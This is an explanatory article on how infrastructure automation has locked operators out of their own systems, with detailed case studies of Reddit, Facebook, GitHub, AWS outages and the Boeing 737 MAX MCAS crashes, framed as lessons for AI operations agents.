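# Automation that locks operators out: infrastructure outages and the lessons for AI agents

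## What does it mean for automation to lock its operators out?

Companies that run large computer systems use software for much of the routine upkeep, such as restarting crashed servers, adding machines when traffic rises, moving work away from faulty equipment and suspending accounts that look stolen. Operators, the people responsible for keeping a system running, step in when the software cannot fix a problem. A lockout occurs when the automation, or a fault that it caused or spread, keeps operators from seeing, changing or stopping their system. Lockouts have turned simple mistakes into outages of several hours. They are also relevant to AI operations agents, which companies have begun to use for this work. These agents are language-model systems that can investigate faults and change live systems through tools.

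### A program that keeps ten servers running

Much of this automation consists of control loops, programs that repeatedly compare a system's measured state with a target and act to close the gap. *Controllers*, a page in the manual for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, explains the idea with a thermostat. Someone sets a temperature, and the thermostat measures the room and switches equipment on or off to bring the room closer to that temperature. The set temperature is the desired state, the stored description of how things should be. The loop keeps measuring and correcting for as long as it runs.

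Suppose an online shop runs on ten servers. Its engineers have stored that number in a settings file, and a program counts the running servers every few seconds and starts more whenever there are fewer than ten. An operator notices that two servers are corrupting orders and shuts them down for repair. The program counts eight and has both running again within a minute. The program is working as designed, but its data doesn't distinguish a server that someone shut down from one that crashed. If the operator shuts them down again, the program will restart them again.

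If the operator changes the stored number to eight, the program will leave the two machines off. This can be difficult in a real system. Kubernetes runs many control loops at once, each managing one aspect of the system, and some of them act on what others report. During a fault, an operator has to work out which loop is undoing the repair and where its desired state is stored.

Counting servers is a crude measure, because a server can be on but not working. The shop's program therefore also runs a health check, an automatic test that decides whether a component stays in service. It requests a page from each server every few seconds, and a server that fails several times in a row gets no more customers. The other servers take over its share, which is called failover. Health checks and failover are parts of self-healing, the automatic detection and repair of faults, which depends on the health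 checks being accurate. During the Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of October 2025, healthy machines failed their checks because network information was slow to spread, and failover took working capacity out of service until engineers disabled it. *Quick thoughts on the recent AWS outage*, a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, argues that such automation removes a known class of failures but introduces another that is rarer and can be much more severe.

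Suppose next that the engineers install a new version of the shop's software and customers' orders begin to fail. The usual remedy is a rollback, a return to the previous version or settings. *Failures and Fixes* (Sillito and Kutomi, 2020), a study of how engineers respond to incidents, describes the normal case, in which an engineer gets an alert, sees that the trouble began with a new release, reverses the release and watches the measurements recover. To do this, the engineer must still be able to send commands to the system.

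Examining that assumption requires two last terms, data plane and control plane. The data plane does the work for users, and in the shop it is the ten servers that show pages and take payments. The control plane configures and manages the rest, and it consists of the stored number, the program that enforces it and the console where operators type their commands. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* makes the same distinction: launching a rented server is a control-plane action, while the running server is part of the data plane. AWS deliberately makes its data planes simpler, and it considers control planes statistically more likely to fail. It therefore designs each data plane to keep running in its existing state when the control plane is down, a property that AWS's *Static stability* describes. This design helps the shop's customers more than its operators, because operators' commands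 go through the control plane, which is more likely to fail.

### Reversal, blocked repair and revoked access

The ten-server story is a case of reversal, in which an operator makes a change and automation undoes it. Something similar happened at Reddit in August 2016, when a package manager (a program that installs and maintains other software) switched a scaling program back on after engineers had turned it off. In a reversal, the operator can see the system and has every permission needed, but automation keeps undoing the changes until someone pauses the loop or edits its desired state.

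In a blocked repair, by contrast, the operator knows the fix and has permission to make it, but cannot reach the place where it must be made. If the shop's engineers run the operators' console on the same ten servers as the shop to save money, a bad release that brings down the shop also brings down the console, which the operators need to reverse the release. Engineers call this a circular dependency, because the tool for repairing the system depends on the system itself. An overload can also block repair. At OpenAI in December 2024, engineers could not remove a faulty service because they had to do so through the control plane, which was too overloaded to reach.

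In blocked repair, operators' commands often never arrive, even though no program is overriding them. The automation that triggered the trouble may have stopped running. Anyone who takes "lockout" to mean only automation that overrides its operators will miss these cases.

When an operator's access is revoked, the system is still reachable and a colleague could repair it, but it no longer accepts that operator. For example, an engineer trying to end an outage might enter a burst of unusual commands at three in the morning, and a security program might classify them as the work of a thief and suspend the account. Or a program that clears out old accounts might read an incomplete staff list and delete valid ones. A second console would not help, because someone with a working account and the authority to use it has to restore the lost permission. One incident can combine several of these problems,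 for instance when the only tool for restoring accounts requires a login.

An ordinary outage leaves the operators in control. If a disk fails and the shop goes offline, customers may wait for hours, but the operators can see the fault, replace the disk and restart the service. A lockout can also happen without an outage. The shop may keep selling normally while its control plane is down, and nobody notices until someone needs to change something.

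A deliberate attack can look much the same to operators, since an intruder who changes every password also locks them out. But an attacker wants them out and will react to their efforts to return, so they must remove the intruder before they can trust the system again. After a lockout by automation, they mostly need a way back in. Operators may not know at the start of an incident which of the two they are facing, and companies often clarify this afterwards. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, the company's account of its 2024 outage, states near the top that a security incident did not cause the outage.

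### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Whatever form a lockout takes, a person usually has to end it. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, gives reasons to expect that person to be unprepared. The paper is about industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks, but software engineers still cite it.

She argued that designers may see the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to eliminate the role. They automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify and leave the operator the ones they could not work out how to automate. The operator then has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

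Operators need skill to take over from automation, and skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and swings above and below the target. After a long period of watching a machine do the work, the expert may be a beginner again. Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what follows. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must act quickly in an emergency doesn't have that time, even though something has gone wrong and the task requires more skill than usual.

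Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Companies also install computers because they can make decisions faster and weigh more factors than people can, so operators cannot check those decisions as they happen. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". She added that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it, so that nobody sees the trend until it is beyond control, and she advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

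She recommended countering the loss of skill with practice, either a short period of hands-on control in every shift or time on a simulator. But operators cannot rehearse a fault that nobody has imagined, so training has to teach general strategies for unfamiliar problems as well as set responses. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene.

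Automation can still help, and Bainbridge cited research in which control in a complex cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot than without one. She inferred what operators would probably find hard from laboratory and plant studies, and did not measure outages. The operators she described take over with rusty skills but working controls. A lockout is worse in one respect, because the operator may also lack working controls.

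Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, applies the argument to AI. Kalache, a former reliability engineer at LinkedIn, points out that engineers safely learn how their systems fail by handling routine incidents, and that AI tools now resolve many of those incidents. This is a practitioner's concern, offered without figures. There is experimental evidence for related activities. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) cites work by Bastani and colleagues, who found that unrestricted use of generative AI improved high-school students' results during practice but lowered their exam scores once they lost access. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review a wider set of such findings and conclude that supervising AI agents erodes the abilities that supervision requires. Much of this evidence comes from study, writing,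 medicine and programming, so applying it to people who repair live systems is plausible but still an inference. The loss of skill is also not inevitable. *Managing the Human Fallback* criticises earlier research for treating it as a by-product of automation, when a firm can decide how much skill to maintain.

### How far to trust a company's account of its own failure

The evidence on lockouts comes from companies' post-incident reports, official inquiries, incident collections and tests. Most of the detail comes from the post-incident reports, in which a company that had an outage publishes its own account of what happened, the causes and the planned fixes.

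Companies publish these reports mainly to restore confidence among customers, journalists and market analysts, according to Adaptive Capacity Labs' *What makes public posts about incidents different from analysis write-ups* (2021). Companies choose which incidents to write about, usually severe or conspicuous ones, and public relations or legal staff often write, edit or approve the text. The posts very rarely link to earlier incidents, because a repeat would make it harder to assure readers that the company has understood the problem. One exception is GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), which told readers that an outage of nearly eight hours was the company's second significant incident that month. Internal write-ups tend instead to record what people tried, what confused them and which options they rejected.

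Sillito and Kutomi reviewed 584 public reports and found that most gave the cause and the fix but left out how engineers had detected and investigated the problem. For lockouts, this omission matters most, because it covers the hours in which operators discover that a command does not take lasting effect or a login does not work. They filled in these details for fifteen incidents by interviewing engineers, who tended to recall notable incidents over routine ones.

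Disclosure also varies between companies. In *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports*, Chu, Ilager and colleagues (2026) gathered 3,087 notices that AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud published between 2016 and 2024. The AWS notices averaged 151 words, and neither AWS nor Google disclosed detailed root causes in their notices. AWS does publish fuller accounts of some major outages, including the one in October 2025, so the public record is detailed mainly for the largest failures.

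Some statements in a company's report are nonetheless more credible than others. Start and end times are hard to fake when thousands of customers saw the service go down. Admissions that embarrass the company are also fairly safe to believe. OpenAI, for example, had little to gain by conceding that its engineers could not reach their own control plane. An assurance that a fault will never recur is much less credible, and promised repairs are somewhere in between. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) found that engineers complete most of the changes proposed after incidents, though on average no faster than other work, and a completed change may still not prevent the next fault. Omissions prove very little, so an outage may have involved a lockout even if the report doesn't mention one.

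Official inquiries can correct for some of this, because investigators with legal powers can demand records that a company would rather keep private. Regulators can also make reporting compulsory. In 2004 the FCC, the US communications regulator, adopted rules that require telephone, cable, satellite and other communications providers to report outages. Most accounts of failures in cloud and software services are voluntary.

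Collections of incident reports make comparison possible. The largest used here is the VOID, a database of more than 10,000 public incident reports. For *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Courtney Nash (2024), who heads the VOID, searched it for terms such as "automated" and "load balancer" and analyzed 189 of the 459 reports she found. A collection has the same biases as the reports in it. It also cannot show how often automation fails, because nobody publishes a report when a program restarts a server without customers noticing. Summaries can introduce further errors, as two accounts of the 2016 Reddit outage did. BYU SE's *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11*, an entry in an online set of incident summaries, dates the outage to 2017. The Register (2016) reported that Reddit had turned off ZooKeeper, the coordination service it was upgrading, but the engineers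 had turned off the scaling program.

Tests don't depend on self-interested testimony. Engineers can break part of a system on purpose and see whether the repair route still works, and researchers can set an AI agent to work on a copy of a live system and record everything it does. Testers know what the fault was and can repeat the trial, but they can only try the faults they think of. Sillito and Kutomi observed that test cases often miss defects that cause trouble only when several rare conditions coincide.

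## How does automation undo what operators do?

### Reddit, August 2016

Reddit gets about half as much traffic at night as during the day. In 2016 it saved money with an autoscaler, a program that rents more servers from AWS when the site is busy and gives them up when it is quiet. Neil Williams explained how the autoscaler worked and how it went wrong in *The Evolution of Reddit.com's Architecture*, a talk he gave as head of the site's infrastructure team. A small program on each server registered with ZooKeeper, a coordination service, and the autoscaler treated any server missing from that register as dead. The autoscaler also managed the cache servers, which hold frequently used data in memory to reduce the load on the databases. Reddit kept the number of cache servers fixed, but the autoscaler replaced any that died.

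On August 11, Reddit's engineers were moving ZooKeeper to a newer private network within AWS, the last step of a long migration. They planned to start a new ZooKeeper cluster, stop the autoscaler so that it could not interfere, switch the servers to the new cluster, and only then switch the autoscaler and restart it. They had switched about a third of the servers when about a third of Reddit's machines suddenly shut down.

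Puppet, a configuration management tool, ran every half hour on the autoscaler's machine to keep its software and settings matched to a stored configuration. According to the summary by BYU SE, which calls the tool a package manager, it detected a manual change to the configuration and reversed it, which restarted the autoscaler. The autoscaler was still reading the old register, which no longer listed the servers that had moved to the new one. The autoscaler terminated many application and cache servers in 16 seconds, according to Reddit's post-incident report.

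The site was unavailable for about 90 minutes and slow for about 90 more, according to Educative's *Outage Amplification*. The application servers were fairly easy to replace, but the site stayed slow because new cache servers start empty. Requests that the caches would normally have answered went to the databases, which could not handle that many.

Accounts differ on how many of Reddit's servers the autoscaler shut down. O'Reilly's *Governor*, an excerpt from a book on software reliability, reports that it was nearly all of them. Williams's figure of a third is more believable, because he ran the team and the figure matches the share of servers that engineers had already moved.

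Reddit then began building a new autoscaler that will not act on a large number of servers at once. It also checks whether the service on a machine is working, while the old one checked only that the machine had registered. Williams thought a peer-reviewed checklist with extra protection at each step would have helped too. For example, if the engineers had put an exit command at the top of the autoscaler's script, it would have done nothing when Puppet started it. The limit on large terminations would not have kept the autoscaler off, but it is probably the more useful change because it works even when nobody has foreseen the problem.

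### Why a manual change doesn't last

Puppet worked as Reddit had set it up, much like the program that kept restarting the online shop's servers. Its stored configuration specified that the autoscaler should be running, so when the engineers stopped it, Puppet started it again. The engineers had a good reason for stopping it, but that reason was in their migration plan, which Puppet did not read. An override lasts only if the operator writes it where the control loop reads it, which at Reddit was the stored configuration.

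The delay before the reversal made things worse. A manual change works at first, so the operator checks it, sees the right result and moves on. At Reddit, Puppet could reverse the change up to half an hour later, in the middle of work that depended on it. If Puppet had run every ten seconds, the engineers would probably have noticed the autoscaler restarting before they moved any servers.

Automation can also undo an operator's fix in Kubernetes. Many companies store the desired state of a Kubernetes cluster as files in a code repository, and a tool such as Argo CD or Flux compares the cluster with the files. Engineers can set the tool to correct any difference automatically. With this setup, colleagues can review each change before it takes effect, and a rollback only requires restoring an earlier version of the files. But suppose a payment program keeps crashing at night because it runs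 out of memory, and the operator on duty raises its memory limit directly in the cluster. The crashes stop, but only until the tool restores the old limit from the repository. To make the fix last, the operator has to pause the tool or edit the file, which may require a colleague's approval and automatic tests. If the repository runs on the cluster that is failing, the operator may not be able to edit the file at all.

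Two control loops can also repeatedly override each other's changes to the same value. Kubernetes has an autoscaler, which might raise the number of copies of a program from three to ten as traffic grows. If the file in the repository sets the number at three, the repository tool will cut the copies back to three and the autoscaler will raise them again, even though both are working correctly. An operator who sees the number jumping may suspect a colleague, or may set it by hand and add a third source of changes. The usual solution is to leave the number out of the file, so that only the autoscaler sets it. Such conflicts can be much harder to spot when they depend on timing. In the AWS outage of October 2025, for example, two automated programs updating the same network address record left it empty (Gupta, 2025, *Cloud Outages, Fast and Slow*).

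### Facebook, September 2010

Facebook's outage on September 23, 2010, involved stored state that was wrong, not just out of date as at Reddit, and the outage continued after the state was corrected.

Facebook kept its configuration values in a cluster of databases, with copies in a cache for speed. When a server found an invalid value in the cache, it fetched a fresh copy from the databases. Facebook (2010) explained that this worked well when only the cached copy was bad. On the day of the outage, the company changed a stored value to one that its checking software classed as invalid. Every server that used the value tried to replace it, but the fresh copy was also invalid. The servers sent hundreds of thousands of queries a second, which overwhelmed the databases.

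Engineers fixed the original problem, but the queries continued. When a server got an error from an overloaded database, it treated the error as another invalid value and deleted its cached copy, so it had to query the database again. Each failed query therefore led to more queries, and this automated response kept the fix from reaching the servers that needed it.

To break the cycle, Facebook had to stop all traffic to the databases, which meant turning off the whole site. It let users back slowly once the databases had recovered. The site was down for about two and a half hours, Facebook's worst outage in more than four years. Afterwards, the company left the correcting system off while it looked for a new design. In one place, Gupta's slides list the root cause as an invalid change made by an automated system, but Facebook said it made the change itself and the automation turned it into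 an outage.

Reddit had a similar failure in early 2016, some months before it lost its servers. Engineers could give a busy discussion its own processing queue to keep it from slowing the rest of the site, and they did this when a major news event drew many comments. Older comments were still waiting in the ordinary queue, so replies in the new queue came up for processing before the comments they answered. The site's software classed the discussion as damaged, and page requests kept adding messages to have it rebuilt. These messages soon filled the memory of the program that held all the queues. Engineers had to restart the program, which erased every waiting message, including those for unrelated parts of the site. Williams said that Reddit now limits the size of each queue. Such a limit would have confined the disruption to that one discussion.

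In this case the engineers had used a feature built for the purpose. The repair routine could not distinguish an operator's half-finished change from corrupted data.

### GitHub, September 2012

Operators can pause the automation before they change anything. GitHub did this in September 2012, and the automation stayed paused, but ending the pause caused a second outage.

GitHub had just moved its main database to a cluster of three servers. One server, the master, accepted changes. The cluster software ran health checks and moved the master role to another server if the master failed. On Monday, September 10, a change to the database's structure put so much load on the master that it failed its health check. The software moved the role and stopped the database on the old master. The new master had not yet loaded frequently used data into memory, so it was slow and also failed its check, and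 the software moved the role back to the first server. An engineer then turned on maintenance mode, which stops all health checks and automatic failovers, and the site slowly recovered, according to the engineer's own account (GitHub, 2012).

After the failovers, one of the other servers should have begun copying its data from a different master, but maintenance mode had also prevented that. The next morning a developer noticed that the server was returning wrong results. The engineer decided to end maintenance mode so that the software could fix this.

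The cluster software crashed during the attempt, and the three servers split into a group of two and a group of one that ignored most of each other's messages. Engineers had configured the cluster to act only when a majority of servers agreed, but both groups tried to choose a master anyway. At 8:19 the lone server, which had out-of-date data, became master. The engineers noticed and switched it off at 8:26, which cut off all access to the database and took GitHub down. In those seven minutes, mismatched records had opened 16 private repositories to people who had no right to see them. When the engineers tried to repair the remaining cluster, their changes to its state did not take effect, and they had to restart the cluster software. Over the two days, GitHub was down for an hour and 46 minutes and badly slowed for another hour.

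Pausing automation therefore carries its own risks. The system keeps changing during the pause, nothing makes the routine corrections, and when the automation resumes, it has to handle a situation its designers may never have tested.

GitHub concluded that any member of its operations team, asked whether these failovers should happen, would have answered with "a resounding no". It changed the software so that only a person could start a failover of the main database. By 2016 it had dropped that policy and wanted its newer failover program, Orchestrator, to complete recovery within 30 seconds, which is too little time to wake someone up (GitHub, 2016). In 2018 Orchestrator responded to a break in the network by sending all new data to the West Coast data center. InfoQ (2018) reported that the West Coast databases had taken in nearly 40 minutes of new data by the time engineers understood the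 situation. The engineers could not simply switch back, because the East Coast also held several seconds of data that had never been copied across. Requiring a human decision avoids wrong failovers but makes outages longer when a server really does fail.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Flight recorders capture each action by the pilots and each response by the automation, a level of detail that companies' accounts of software outages seldom include. Data from two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show, second by second, how automation reversed the pilots' corrections. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. In both, a system called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) acted on a false sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down after the pilots had raised it.

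MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the large adjustable surface on the tail. Pilots use the stabilizer to trim the aircraft, which means balancing it so that it holds its pitch without constant force on the controls. Boeing added MCAS to improve handling at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, and it relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

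KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, explains why the pilots' corrections did not last. They could stop or reverse MCAS at any time with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but doing so also reset it. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Boeing designed MCAS on the assumption that pilots would use the switches to bring the aircraft fully back into balance. On a 737, pulling back on the control column normally stops the stabilizer from moving nose-down, but Boeing disabled this older safeguard whenever MCAS was active because MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back.

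#### Lion Air 610

On Lion Air 610, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right. At 23:25:40 UTC, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for six seconds. The captain trimmed nose-up for seven seconds, then for one more second at 23:25:54. At 23:26:00, MCAS started again. In the last six and a half minutes, the flight recorder logged at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs by the pilots.

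For most of that time the captain kept up with MCAS, and his corrections usually brought the stabilizer back above 5 units on the cockpit scale, where a lower number means more nose-down. At 23:30:48 he asked the first officer to take over. The first officer's corrections were shorter than the movements they had to cancel. At 23:31:00, for instance, MCAS ran for eight seconds and he corrected for one. In less than a minute the stabilizer went from 5.4 units to 0.3, and he was pulling on the column with a force of 93 pounds. The recording ended at 23:31:54.

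The Lion Air crew had little to tell them what they were fighting. A warning that the two sensors disagreed should have been standard on the aircraft, but a software error made it work only with an optional display, which Lion Air and about four-fifths of other airlines had not bought.

On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same fault and landed safely. The recorder data indicate that they cut power to the stabilizer motor with the cutout switches next to the thrust levers. When they later restored power, the nose-down movements returned, and they cut it again. They trimmed the aircraft with a hand-turned wheel for the rest of the flight. The switches could therefore stop MCAS, but the data contain no sign that the crew of flight 610 used them.

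#### Ethiopian 302

The crew of Ethiopian 302 used the cutout switches within 40 seconds of the first MCAS activation. The Ethiopian Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022) gives the sequence below. The stabilizer was at 4.6 units before the sequence began.

| Time | Event | Stabilizer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | MCAS activates for nine seconds | 2.1 units |
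| 05:40:14 | Captain trims nose-up for about two seconds | 2.3 units |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS activates again; captain starts trimming nose-up six seconds later and continues for nine seconds | 2.3 units |
| 05:40:38 | Crew most likely moves the switches to cutout | 2.3 units |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS issues a third command, with no effect | 2.3 units |
| 05:43:11 | Power is back on; crew makes two short nose-up inputs | 2.3 units |
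| 05:43:21 | MCAS activates for about five seconds | 1 unit |
| 05:43:44 | Recordings end | |

The switches did stop MCAS, as its failed third command shows. But they cut power to the motor that the pilots' own electric trim also used. The stabilizer stayed where it was, well below its position before MCAS first acted, and the pilots had to hold the nose up by pulling on the column with an average force of 94 pounds. They could still trim by turning a wheel by hand, but the first officer tried it for a few seconds and reported that it was not working. The right-hand instruments, which were accurate, showed the aircraft above its maximum operating speed of 340 knots, and air loads on the tail at such speeds probably made the wheel too heavy to turn.

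After two and a half minutes the captain said the pitch was "not enough", then said "Put them up", and the cockpit recorder picked up a click that sounded like the switches going back on. Restoring power gave the pilots their electric trim again, but it also let MCAS move the stabilizer. The pilots made two brief trim inputs, and about five seconds after the second one MCAS moved the stabilizer to 1 unit. The nose fell from slightly above the horizon to almost 8 degrees below it in three and a half seconds.

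Investigators still disagree about the background to the crash. The Ethiopian report named only the activation of MCAS as the probable cause, according to Flightradar24, and the American NTSB and its French counterpart took the unusual step of publishing separate comments. The NTSB concluded that something, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor and broken off its vane. It also called the report misleading on whether crews had documentation about MCAS, since Boeing had sent information to every 737 MAX operator four months earlier. Neither point changes the recorded sequence of events. The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, and Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it needs both sensors to agree, activates only once, and never moves the stabilizer further than pilots can counter with the column.

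#### Where the comparison with servers fails

In the crashes, as in the server cases, stopping the automation did not reverse what it had already done. Reddit's engineers had to refill their caches long after the autoscaler had finished. When Ethiopian 302's crew stopped MCAS, the stabilizer was already out of position and they had no easy way to move it back.

Reddit's engineers, however, could have made their override permanent by changing the configuration file that Puppet enforced. MCAS responded to a sensor rather than a stored setting, so the pilots' only lasting override was to cut the power. In this respect MCAS was closer to GitHub's failover software, which acted on health checks that wrongly reported a failure.

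An aircraft also cannot stop in the air while its crew works out what is wrong. Facebook's engineers ended their outage by turning off the site, which was expensive and embarrassing but safe. Reddit could rent new servers within minutes. Both companies could take an hour over a decision. The pilots of Ethiopian 302 had less than four minutes from the first MCAS activation to the end of the recording, and they spent much of that time pulling hard on the controls.

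In other respects the pilots' problem was simpler. A single motor moved the stabilizer, and the pilots could reach the switches that cut its power. An operator of a large computer system may first have to find which control loop is undoing their changes.

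## Why can self-repair make an outage worse?

The AWS outage of October 19 and 20, 2025, started in software that AWS had built to handle faults. It hit the company's Northern Virginia region and lasted about fourteen and a half hours. Engineers fixed the original fault in under three hours. They spent most of the remaining time dealing with repair systems that had jammed or were taking working equipment out of service.

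### AWS, October 2025

#### How two programs emptied an address record

The fault affected DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. DynamoDB's addresses belong to load balancers, which share incoming requests among servers. The list of load balancers changes constantly as AWS adds capacity and equipment fails, so AWS automated the DNS updates. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two programs that made them. The DNS Planner monitored the load balancers and regularly produced a new plan for which ones to use and how much traffic to send to each. The DNS Enactor applied the plan by changing the DNS records.

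AWS ran three Enactors in separate groups of data centers, so that the others could carry on if one stopped. All three worked independently on the same records. Before applying a plan, each Enactor checked once that it was newer than the last one applied, so that an old plan wouldn't replace a newer one. One check was normally enough because the Enactor finished quickly.

On the night of the outage, one Enactor was unusually slow. The sequence is easier to follow with plan numbers, which are invented here:

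1. The slow Enactor picked up plan 100, checked that it was newer than the plan in force, and began updating addresses. It had to retry several of them.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced plans 101 to 120. A second Enactor picked up plan 120 and quickly applied it to every address.
3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
4. At about the same moment, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced plan 120 with plan 100. Its check was by now out of date.
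5. The clean-up deleted plan 100 because it was so old. That plan was now in force at the main address, so the deletion removed every machine from the record.

From 11:48 PM Pacific time, programs that looked up DynamoDB's main address could not connect. Deleting the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state in which none of the three Enactors could apply another plan. An ordinary control loop would have corrected the record with the next plan, but here engineers had to repair it by hand.

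Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which program acts first. A second check just before writing would probably have prevented it, as would a clean-up that never deleted a plan in use. Running three Enactors protected AWS against losing one, but it also let two working Enactors interfere with each other. AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide after the outage and said it would fix the race before turning them back on.

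#### Tools and accounts that stopped working

Engineers had identified the DNS record as the source by 12:38 AM, but the fault had also disabled some of their tools. Temporary fixes restored the most important tools by 1:15 AM, which AWS says unblocked the rest of the recovery.

Many operators at AWS's customers could not sign in to the AWS console until 1:25 AM, and they could not open or read support cases until 2:40 AM. The Support Center had moved to another region, as AWS had designed it to, but it still relied on a separate system for information about customers' accounts. AWS had programmed it to bypass that system if requests to it failed. During the outage, the account system responded with invalid data instead of failing, so the bypass did not activate and the Support Center blocked legitimate customers.

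#### The lease system

Engineers had restored all the DNS information by 2:25 AM. Customers' existing servers had run normally throughout, but customers still could not start new ones.

A program called DropletWorkflow Manager tracks the physical machines on which AWS places rented servers. It holds a lease, or time-limited claim, on each machine and renews it by checking the machine's state every few minutes. These checks needed DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since shortly before midnight. AWS does not start new rented servers on a machine without a lease.

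Once DynamoDB was back, the manager tried to re-establish leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out before the manager could finish them, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. The manager was fully occupied but made no progress, a condition AWS calls congestive collapse. Engineers had no faulty part to replace or bad change to reverse, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering from the collapse.

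The engineers tried several measures, taking care not to cause new problems. At 4:14 AM they began limiting the incoming work and restarting some of the manager's machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were restored by 5:28 AM, about three hours after the DNS repair.

#### Health checks that removed working machines

New servers could now start, but many had no network connection. Another program, Network Manager, had to send each one its network settings, and it had a large backlog of delayed changes to work through.

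This backlog caused errors in the health checks for Network Load Balancer, a service that spreads traffic over customers' servers. The health check system began using new servers before their network settings had arrived, so checks failed even though the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy. A failed check took a machine out of service, and the next successful check put it back. The constant switching overloaded the health check system and delayed its checks. The delays triggered automatic failover away from entire groups of data centers, which removed more working capacity. Some customers no longer had enough to handle their traffic.

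AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM engineers turned off the repair system, automatic failover. This returned the healthy machines to service and stopped the connection errors. The engineers turned failover back on at 2:09 PM, after new servers were starting normally.

| Time (PDT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 PM, October 19 | DynamoDB's address record becomes empty; lease checks begin to fail |
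| 12:38 AM, October 20 | Engineers identify the DNS record as the source |
| 1:15 AM | Temporary fixes restore key internal tools |
| 2:25 AM | Engineers finish restoring DNS; the lease system starts to recover, then jams |
| 4:14 AM | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarts |
| 5:28 AM | All leases are back; the network settings backlog begins to clear |
| 6:52 AM | Monitoring detects the health check failures |
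| 9:36 AM | Engineers disable automatic failover |
| 10:36 AM | Network settings reach new servers at normal speed |
| 1:50 PM | New servers start normally, without limits on requests |
| 2:09 PM | Engineers re-enable automatic failover |
| 2:20 PM | AWS's stated end of the event |

Two other services had similar trouble. From 7:04 AM, the failed health checks caused automation to shut down some of the servers used by Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand. AWS could not readily replace them while new servers were failing to start. Redshift, a data analysis service, automatically replaces a machine when its login credentials expire. Credentials expired during the outage, and the automation began replacements it could not finish. This left the affected databases stuck partway through a modification and unable to answer queries. AWS restored the last of them at 4:05 AM on October 21,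 almost 14 hours after the stated end of the event.

### Why an overload can outlast its cause

The lease system stayed jammed after DynamoDB recovered, so the original fault cannot explain why it kept failing. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) gave this pattern its name. In a metastable failure, a temporary trigger overloads a system, and the system's response creates enough extra work to keep it overloaded after the trigger is gone. That extra work often comes from a feature engineers added to make the system more efficient or reliable, such as automatic retries.

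The framework distinguishes three states. In a stable state, load is low enough that the system recovers from any temporary overload without help. In a vulnerable state, the system runs well, but a large enough shock can push it into the third state, a lasting overload in which it completes almost no useful work.

Companies choose to run in the vulnerable state because it saves a great deal of money. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache answers 90% of requests, the same database can support a service that receives 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails, the database gets ten times the load it can handle. Reddit's databases had this problem in August 2016.

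#### A worked example

Huang and colleagues also describe a server that can answer 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Something slows it to 600 a second for a while. Clients, the programs sending the requests, start to retry, which doubles the load to 1,400 a second. When the server returns to full speed, it is still overloaded.

To see why the server doesn't recover, suppose also that each client waits two seconds for an answer, resends the request once, waits another two seconds and gives up. The server handles requests in order of arrival and can't detect that a client has stopped waiting.

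At first, 700 requests arrive each second and the server answers 600, so the queue grows by 100 a second. After 12 seconds it contains 1,200 requests, which is two seconds' work. Requests that join the queue after this point will time out, and clients will send them again. The repeats start arriving two seconds later and bring the load to 1,400 a second, so the queue grows by 800 a second. If the slowdown ends after 20 seconds, 6,200 requests are waiting.

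The server can again answer 1,000 requests a second, but a new request waits more than six seconds, and its client gives up after four. The server therefore works at full speed on answers that no client will use. Every client still sends its request twice, so 1,400 requests arrive each second and the queue grows by 400 a second. Without retries, the same slowdown would have left 2,000 requests waiting, and the server would have cleared them in about seven seconds.

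To end the overload, engineers have to bring arrivals below 1,000 a second. Each new request is followed by a repeat, so they must let in fewer than 500 new requests a second. Turning away only 100 of the 700 would leave 600, which the server could easily handle on a normal day, but with repeats they would produce 1,200 arrivals a second and the queue would keep growing.

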